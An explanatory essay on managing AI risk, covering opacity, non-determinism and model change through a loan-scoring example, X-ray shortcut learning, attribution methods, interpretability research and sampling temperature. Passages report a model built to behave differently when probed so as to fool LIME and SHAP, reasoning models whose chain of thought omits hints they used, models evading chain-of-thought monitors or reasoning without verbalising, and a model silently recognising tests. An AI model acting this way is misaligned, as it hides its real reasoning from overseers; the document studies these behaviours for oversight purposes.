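# Opacity, Non-determinism and Change in AI Risk Management, and the Trade-off Between Explainability and Performance

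## What risk control assumes about the system it controls

Risk control is the cycle in which an organisation finds the ways a system could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each is, reduces them, checks the result and watches the system in use. Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers run some version of it, and most versions are older than machine learning. They suit systems that engineers can take apart and examine, that behave the same way each time under the same conditions, and that stay as they were when they were approved. Machine-learning systems often have none of these properties. One remedy is to choose a model simple enough for a person to follow. This may reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

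### Models, training and agents

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. For example, a lender might use one to predict whether an applicant for a personal loan will default, meaning stop repaying, within two years. The inputs are facts such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and the output is a probability of default. The model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how much each input counts. In training, a program goes through records of past loans, whose outcomes the lender already knows, and gradually changes the parameters so that the predictions fit those outcomes better. Nobody writes a rule about missed payments, so any such rule is only implicit in the final values of the parameters.

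A logistic regression, a traditional tool for this job, has roughly one parameter per input, and an analyst can read them directly. A deep network passes the inputs through several layers of simple units. Each unit adds up what it receives, weighted by parameters, applies a non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), traces the difficulty of explaining such networks to this structure. Thousands of parameters, often more than there are data points, interact non-linearly, so nobody can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs.

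A large language model is a very large deep network trained on text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Given a passage, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A random draw picks one of the likely tokens, which is added to the passage, and the process repeats. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026.) For the lender, an agent might read an applicant's bank statements, request missing documents and draft a decision.

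The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a default model ranks applicants. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two defaulters had scores of 0.30 and 0.08, and three borrowers who repaid had 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the lender halved every predicted probability, the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would expect half the losses. A high AUC is therefore evidence that the model ranks applicants well, but not that about 3% of applicants with a predicted risk of 3% will default.

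### The cycle, step by step

The cycle begins when the lender writes down the model's intended use. The model will score applications for unsecured loans of up to £10,000 from adults in one country, and staff will decide borderline cases. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, calls this stage "scope, context and criteria". The criteria are the amounts of risk the lender will accept, and it should set them before seeing any results.

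The next step is to list the hazards. The model might underestimate the probability of default for one group of applicants, so that the lender makes loans it should have refused. It might overestimate the probability for another group and shut out people who would have repaid, which can also amount to unlawful discrimination. A data feed might deliver monthly incomes where the model needs annual ones. A refused applicant might ask for the reason when nobody at the lender knows it. A common way to build such a list is to ask, for each part of the system, what would happen if it were wrong.

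The lender then estimates likelihood and severity. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework for AI that the US standards institute published in January 2023, treats risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. ISO 31000 also counts favourable surprises as risk, but only harm matters here. Say the lender loses 60% of a £10,000 loan when the borrower defaults, and charges every borrower £250 up front to cover such losses. At a predicted default rate of 3%, the expected loss is £180 and the loan is profitable. If the true rate among seasonal workers is 6%, the expected loss is £360, and the lender loses £110 on average on each loan to them. Two thousand such loans a year cost it £220,000. This calculation is easy once the 6% rate is known, but it is hard to judge how probable it is that the model is this wrong about some group the lender has not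 thought of. The harm to people wrongly refused loans is also harder to express in pounds.

The lender could reduce the risk by sending seasonal workers' applications to a person, capping the size of their loans, or collecting better data and retraining the model. Which of these works depends on the cause of the error.

Validation comes next. NIST, borrowing from ISO 9000, defines it as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Meeting the written specification doesn't guarantee this. A model might reach a specified AUC of 0.75 on last year's loans and still be unfit for use, because last year's applicants walked into branches and this year's come from a price-comparison website. Bank guidelines generally call for validators to be independent of the developers, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, and to judge whether the model is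 conceptually sound as well as whether it predicts well.

The lender records the residual risk, which is the risk left over, and a senior person accepts it or stops the project. NIST wants providers to document this risk because it falls on users and on the people the system affects. Once the model is running, the lender monitors it by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, and adds any problems it finds to the list of hazards. If the model predicts default within two years, the lender has to wait two years after the predictions to make the full comparison.

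Banks and insurers have their own form of risk control, called model risk management, in which they document, validate, monitor and limit the models they use. The current US principles for banks exclude generative and agentic models, as the regulator OCC (2026) notes in a separate framework for examiners.

### Inspection, repetition and sameness

Checking a system part by part works only if people can understand what each part represents. Suppose the lender still used a scorecard, a table that adds and subtracts points. Staff could see that it deducts 40 points for a missed payment and gives short contracts no points for job tenure. They could suspect before any test that it would score seasonal workers wrongly, and they could see which line to change. Opacity, the condition in which people cannot follow how a system gets from its input to its output, removes both abilities. A single parameter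 in a deep network does not usually represent job tenure or any other nameable factor. Staff can still list harmful outcomes, but they cannot say which part would produce them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues relay a warning from insurance supervisors that underpriced risks can go undetected for this reason. NIST also cautions that failing to measure a risk does not show it to be high or low.

Testing ordinary software depends on repeatable results. The tester assumes that a program that passes a test will pass again on the same input, and the programmer expects to reproduce a failure in order to find the bug and confirm the repair. Non-determinism means that repeated runs with the same input, or repeated training on the same data, give different results, so passing a test once does not show that the system will pass again. Choosing tokens at random is enough to cause this in a language model.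 Two training runs on the same loan records may also produce models with different parameters that refuse different applicants.

Approval applies to a particular system. The lender's validation file covers one set of parameters and one population of applicants. Retraining replaces the parameters, and a supplier's update may replace the whole model. A recession changes the applicants while the model stays the same. This is a case of drift, a change after deployment in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answer. After any of these changes, the lender's evidence is about a system or setting that no longer exists. Some guidelines on model risk set out a process that firms must follow when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a change when some models update automatically as new data arrive.

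Older systems never met these conditions perfectly. Large programs outgrow what any one engineer can read, timing faults are intermittent, and vendors issue patches every month. The case against machine learning is also easy to overstate. ORNL, a US Department of Energy laboratory, describes AI models without qualification as "dynamic, non-deterministic, and continuously evolving", which does not fit the lender's deep network very well. The network is opaque, its training involved chance, and its applicants change. But with its parameters fixed, it will normally return the same score for the same application, and it will not change until someone retrains it. An agent that runs on an outside supplier's language model is a much worse case, because opacity, non-determinism and change can all affect it from one day to the next. It is therefore useful to ask which assumption fails for each system,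 and at which step.

When several of these assumptions fail at once, the problems compound, because the usual workaround for one failure depends on the other assumptions holding. A team that cannot inspect a system can test it more. If the results vary, the team can repeat the tests many times and estimate how often the system fails. But that takes time, and the estimate holds only for the version tested. Suppose the lender's agent mistakes a seasonal worker's summer wages for a year-round income in one run out of 200. Nobody will find this fault by reading the model's parameters, and a tester who runs each bank statement once will probably miss it. If the fault arrived with last week's update, tests from the month before could not have caught it.

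### NIST and ISO/IEC on the difference from ordinary software

The NIST framework is voluntary and applies to every sector. It organises risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and an appendix listing how AI risks differ from those of traditional software covers all three problems. NIST cites "increased opacity and concerns about reproducibility", says that drift may call for more frequent maintenance, and warns that changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter how a system performs. It also acknowledges that testing standards are underdeveloped, that it can be hard to determine what to test, and that developers cannot document AI to the standard of conventional software "for all but the simplest of cases". A lender can use the list to identify risks, but it includes no rates or thresholds and so gives very little indication of how severe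 those risks are likely to be.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 23894. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds remarks on AI where its drafters saw a need. It adds none to three of the general principles, including the principle that risk management should be structured and comprehensive, but it does expand on the principle that risk management should be dynamic. ISO 31000 already expects risks to come and go as an organisation's circumstances change. ISO/IEC 23894 adds that AI systems are themselves dynamic and that some adapt on their own, so the system being controlled changes as well as its surroundings. It also notes that the complexity of AI makes transparency and explainability harder to achieve. The standard groups the sources of AI risk under seven headings,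 which are listed in ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. One is lack of transparency and explainability, and another is life-cycle issues. Non-determinism has no heading of its own and would presumably go under machine learning.

Medical-device guidance takes the same approach. ISO's technical specification on machine learning, which accompanies the medical-device risk standard ISO 14971, leaves that standard's requirements unchanged. Keeping the cycle is reasonable enough, since a lender still needs to know what could go wrong and how badly. But telling staff to analyse a hazard is of limited help when they have lost the means to do so, and these general documents leave much of that problem to sector regulators and firms.

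Revisions since 2023 have not closed this gap. NIST is revising *AI RMF 1.0*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which bears on opacity, reproducibility or drift. NIST published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. ISO/IEC 23894 is still in its first edition, which CEN/CLC's *Information technology* (2024) adopted unchanged as a European standard.

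### Explainability and interpretability

These documents define "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, which answers why the model produced it. They use "interpretability" for the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, which answers how. NIST reverses these questions, using "explainability" for the mechanism, or how, and "interpretability" for the meaning of the output in context, or why. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction in a footnote. US financial regulators define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is close to NIST's sense, whereas the OECD's definition concerns whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about.

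A rule that says only that loan models must be explainable could be read as requiring the lender to describe how its network computes a score. It could also be read as requiring the lender only to tell a refused applicant that they would have been approved with 15% less debt.

From here on, explainability means the extent to which people can account for a model's outputs to a person, by any method. One method is to use an interpretable model, whose workings a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or the lender's scorecard. The other is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. A black-box model is one that is too complex for a person to follow or whose workings the owner withholds. Explainability comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on who is asking and why.

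Requiring a model to be interpretable limits which models training can produce. NIST accepts that organisations might face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, but leaves them to settle it. A post hoc explanation leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it may misdescribe how the model arrived at them.

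## Opacity: why deep networks are hard to inspect and what explanation methods recover

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The owner of a model may withhold it to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. Readers may lack the expertise to follow code and statistics. The scale and form of the model may also prevent even experts with full access from understanding it. A regulator can address the first source by ordering a company to disclose its model, and a bank can address the second by hiring statisticians, but neither step makes a deep network understandable.

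Lenders face all three problems. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half of the firms that answered a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority only partly understood the AI they used, because it relied on other companies' models. Some suppliers are reluctant to explain how they trained a model, which makes independent validation difficult. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, so even experts may find a decision tree with hundreds of branches opaque in practice, although every branch is visible.

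### Why reading the parameters does not help

Anyone who holds the parameter file of a deep network can reproduce all of its arithmetic. But the file has no labels, and training does not have to give each fact a unit of its own. Suppose that three facts about loan applicants are worth tracking and that a layer has only two units. Training might settle on this arrangement:

| Fact about the applicant | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
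|---|---|---|
| Seasonal work | 1 | 0 |
| Recent house move | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Joint bank account | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For an applicant who has recently moved and has neither of the other features, the units take the values −0.5 and 0.87. The next layer can recover each fact by multiplying these values by the numbers in that fact's row and adding the products. The result is about 1 for the house move and about −0.5 for each of the others, which a non-linear function then removes by turning negative numbers into zero. Two units can therefore store three facts, but the facts can interfere with one another. If the applicant is also a seasonal worker, both facts come out at half strength. This storage also makes the network harder to inspect, because unit 1 has no single meaning and the house move is spread across both units.

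This arrangement is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks and found that they learned superposition when features were rare enough that they seldom occurred together. Many researchers concluded that single units, which they call neurons, were the wrong thing to study. They trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activations (the values its units take for a given input) as a much longer list of features, and studied that list. The list only approximates the activations, so its errors carry over into any explanation that relies on it.

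Researchers now disagree about how tangled real networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the early evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in that network's last layer. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

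Cammarata's figures for language models are rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative directions separately, about 90% of neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as doing "one thing".

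Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more rigorously on a newer Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have repaired, but it worked only where the neuron fired strongly. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons serve unrelated purposes.

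Outside researchers have been less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because a label for every neuron does not show how the neurons combine on a given input. A validator needs to know that too, and a model of this size has over a million neurons. Still, reliable labels would be a large gain for risk control, which has had no way to check a model part by part.

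### Chest X-rays and the hospitals that took them

Studies of chest X-rays provide a well-documented example of what can go wrong in a model nobody can inspect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They trained a deep network on images from the first two and tested it on new images from all three. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

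The likely reason is that pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1% of the NIH ones. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data without looking for signs of disease. A network could easily learn to do this. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of images, and heatmaps highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal marker.

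A network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model relied on it, so Zech and colleagues resampled the data to change only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. With equal rates, they found no significant drop in performance at Indiana. With a tenfold difference, the score at the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is much stronger evidence that the model relied on the hospital than the original performance gap, which could have come from differences in patients or in how each hospital labelled its images.

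The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case, because many developers who needed images quickly took positive ones from new COVID-19 collections and negative ones from older archives. Any trace of the source, such as a typeface or a way of cropping, then revealed the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and measured an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, often pointed to text markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also used a generative network to alter negative images so that the classifier would label them positive, and the changes included some of the same regions.

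In a conventional program, reviewers would probably have found the code that read the corner of the image and asked what it was for. A part-by-part review of the network would have missed this failure. A validator assessing the design would have seen a standard architecture with nothing in it about hospitals, and a team at Indiana investigating a missed pneumonia could not have traced the error to its cause by reading the parameters. Zech and colleagues found the probable cause by retraining the network on different data, which a hospital that has bought a finished model usually cannot do.

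Testing at a new hospital revealed the problem in both sets of models, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that this safeguard is insufficient because a shortcut may also work at the new site. If staff at both hospitals X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that relies on recognising the machine will do well at both and fail when the practice changes. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), more data is not a reliable solution either.

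Another approach examines the data instead of the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each test for one suspicious property, such as sharpness. If such a model can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method needs no access to the network, but it finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

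### Shapley values

Most post hoc explanations of loan models are attributions, which divide a prediction among the input features. The best known are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, UK financial firms use SHAP and simpler measures of feature importance more than any other explanation methods.

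Take a credit model with two features, A for a missed payment and B for heavy debt, and an applicant who has both. Let v stand for the predicted probability of default when the model receives the applicant's real values for the listed features and ordinary values for the rest:

- v(none) = 0.10
- v(A) = 0.20
- v(B) = 0.30
- v(A,B) = 0.60

The features together raise the prediction by 0.50. How much of this is due to the missed payment depends on when it enters. If A comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.20. If it comes after B, it raises it from 0.30 to 0.60. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

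φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A,B) − v(B)] = ½(0.10) + ½(0.30) = 0.20

φ(B) = ½[v(B) − v(none)] + ½[v(A,B) − v(A)] = ½(0.20) + ½(0.40) = 0.30

The two values add up to 0.50, as they must. Shapley proved that this is the only rule under which the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who changes nothing gets zero, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of that player's shares in each. People often cite this proof as a reason to trust SHAP.

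But the two numbers conceal something that a validator would want to know. On its own, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.20, which makes 0.30. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present. This is the interaction:

v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20

The Shapley formula gives half of the interaction to each feature, so the explanation doesn't show that the interaction exists. A second model with v(A) = 0.30 and v(B) = 0.40, and the other two values unchanged, has no interaction but gives the same explanation. The difference matters to the applicant because, without the missed payment, the predicted risk would fall by 0.30 in the first model and by 0.20 in the second. Extensions of SHAP do report interactions between pairs of features, but 20 features make 190 pairs, and the explanation soon becomes too long to follow.

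The analyst must also choose whether "ordinary values" come from one reference applicant or an average over many, and the shares depend on that choice. If the analyst fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, the model may have to score a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The model was not trained on such people, but its predictions for them affect the explanation. Exact calculation can also take a lot of computation. Because 20 features have over a million possible combinations, software often estimates the shares from a sample or exploits the structure of particular models.

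### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a model's prediction for one case by approximating the model near that case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

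The user chooses how close to the original input a copy must be to count. Suppose LIME draws its copies from the four combinations in the credit example. If all four count equally, the coefficients are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, the same as the Shapley values. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that copies with both features changed hardly count, the coefficients approach 0.30 and 0.40, which are the effects of removing one feature at a time. Each pair of coefficients correctly describes the model for its neighbourhood width, but neither pair reveals the interaction by itself.

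LIME can nonetheless help people spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 machine learning students. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. This is an easy version of the X-ray problem, because the shortcut was crude and covered large areas of the picture.

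A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 0.25 or more. Removing the missed payment lowers the applicant's risk to 0.30, which is still refused, while reducing the debt lowers it to 0.20, which is approved. The applicant learns that lower debt would have been enough, which is true of the model and more useful to them than a list of contributions. If the limit were 0.35, either change would be enough, and the lender would have to choose which one to mention. The smallest change may also be impossible for the applicant to make, such as becoming older, and a counterfactual holds only while the lender keeps the same model. It gives a validator a single point on the boundary between approval and refusal, with little indication of where the rest of the boundary lies.

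### Tests of attribution methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that some of these problems are unavoidable for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. For any moderately flexible class of models, an attribution from such a method can be no better than random guessing at answering questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the prediction.

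A model that uses only income illustrates why. Suppose it predicts a risk of 0.60 for an applicant, against an average of 0.10. Completeness requires income's contribution to be 0.50. But predicted risk may be rising, falling or flat at the applicant's income, so the 0.50 doesn't indicate how another £1,000 would change the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary.

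These worst-case results leave open how well attributions describe the models that people train in practice. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this on 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four families of models. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, the model's predictions should be recoverable from it. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added the curves up and compared the total with the model's predictions on unseen data. SHAP did best on real data, where features depend on one another, but slightly worse than partial dependence plots where features were independent. Partial dependence plots are an older method that shows the average prediction at each value of a feature.

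An explanation can score well on this test and still miss an important interaction. If A and B in the credit example are independent and each occurs in half of applicants, the best possible sum of separate effects reproduces 93% of the variance in the model's predictions. But it predicts a risk of 0.55 for applicants with both features, where the model predicts 0.60, and it does not show that the combination is unusually risky.

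Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations to test whether existing quality measures would detect the damage. Measures that reward simple explanations gave the damaged versions better scores than the intact ones, and infidelity, another common measure, failed to detect scrambled explanations. A bank that uses such a score to choose an explanation method could therefore choose a worse one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of any accepted measure of correctness among the limits of these techniques.

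A dishonest developer can deceive some explanation methods. LIME and SHAP both query a model with artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that decided by race for real people but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. LIME then usually named the harmless feature as the most important, while SHAP was fooled less consistently. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replied in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-Like Deception* (2021) that more realistic artificial inputs make the trick much harder. This helps only auditors who control the sampling. An auditor who receives finished explanations from the developer would do better to compare the model's real decisions across groups.

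### Saliency maps

For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. The basic version calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Other versions smooth this result or work from a later layer of the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed, as a minimum requirement, that a saliency map should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. Basic gradient maps changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses a late layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed until the randomisation reached the earliest layers. They still traced the outline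 of the object, much as an edge detector would, so a doctor could have found them convincing even though what the network had learned was destroyed.

Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the test because randomising a network from the top leaves much of the activity in its lower layers intact, so a faithful map might keep some of its structure. They also found that common similarity measures favour noisy maps, which look different after any change. These problems make rankings of methods based on such tests less reliable. However, a map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything still cannot serve as evidence of what the network learned.

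Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image influenced the network. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network detected an infection there, a chest drain or a difference in exposure. Expertise may not help the reader spot the problem. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, cite research in which laypeople based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already knew. If that holds for radiologists, they will tend to accept a map that highlights the lung and reject one that highlights the corner, regardless of which is more faithful to the model. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps more safely, to form a suspicion that they then checked by other means.

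### The stated reasoning of language models

Attribution to input features is less useful for a language model, whose input may be thousands of words long. A language model can instead produce its own explanation. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the lender's agent refuses an application and its chain of thought refers to a missed payment in March, staff can read and check that reasoning. But the chain of thought is itself an output of the network, and the missed payment may have had nothing to do with the refusal.

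Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are now several generations old, but evaluators can use the same method on newer ones by changing something in the input, then checking whether the output changes and whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

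A hint of this kind takes no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a task is too hard for a model to complete without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can find them. On this view, an agent's chain of thought is weak evidence about a quick judgement and much better evidence about a long calculation or a complicated plan.

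The argument depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that is increasing. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lender that relies on reading its agent's reasoning should therefore repeat the check when the supplier changes the model.

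### Circuit tracing and reading activations

The alternative is to look at the computation itself. Anthropic introduces its research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. In March 2025 its researchers published circuit tracing, one of the most detailed attempts to find out. They replaced part of the network with a trained substitute whose features are easier to label than the original neurons. Then, for a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

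Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". To check that these features mattered, the researchers replaced them with features for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". In another case, the model added 36 and 59 using one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, a plausible method taught in school but not the one it had used.

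Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from these graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also omit how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, and the substitute does not reproduce the original perfectly. An incident team might use the method to investigate one bad answer, but a validator would need a far more general method to vouch for millions of future answers.

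By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from seeking a complete account of this kind. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim had been to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but that this has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, and explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

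According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model. One describes activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors used the method to find cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output. They confirmed these findings by independent methods.

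Training does not directly reward a description for being true or easy to understand, and a false detail can survive if it does not harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative on average as training went on, but this does not guarantee that any one description is informative.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activations partway through the network push it towards, and lists them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, like "Texas" in the Dallas example.

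Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that read their activations, according to Lindsey, though these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They also require access to the activations, which a lender that rents a model from a supplier normally lacks. The lender would have to rely on the supplier's monitoring, so even if researchers solved the technical problem, the model would still be opaque to the lender because of secrecy, Burrell's first source of opacity.

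## Non-determinism: why the same input or the same training data can give different results

When people cannot follow how a model works, they have to judge it by its outputs, which is harder if the outputs vary. The variation can arise when a model runs or when a developer trains it, and the two cases have different causes and remedies.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

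p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. Suppose the lender's agent is about to write its recommendation, and only two tokens have a realistic chance: "approve", with a score of 2.0, and "refer", with 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.48, so the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by T doubles both scores, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of "approve" approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

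The random draw is repeatable because a computer generates the same random numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, lets users set a seed for each request so they can repeat a run at any temperature. But this works only if the probabilities stay exactly the same. Suppose the seed produces the number 0.6223, and the program chooses "approve" whenever the number is below the probability of "approve". If that probability is 0.6225 on Monday and 0.6220 on Tuesday, the same seed gives "approve" on Monday and "refer" on Tuesday.

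Turning off the randomness can also make a model worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 real software issues, running each configuration ten times. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 31.4% of the issues at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero. Another, Devstral-2, did equally well at 0.2 and at zero. An operator who wants repeatable outputs therefore needs to check how turning off the randomness affects the particular model's accuracy.

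### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but it often gives different text for the same input because the model's scores change slightly from one run to the next.

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after each operation. A computer that keeps three digits, for example, can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order of addition. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real formats keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can change the last digits of the scores.

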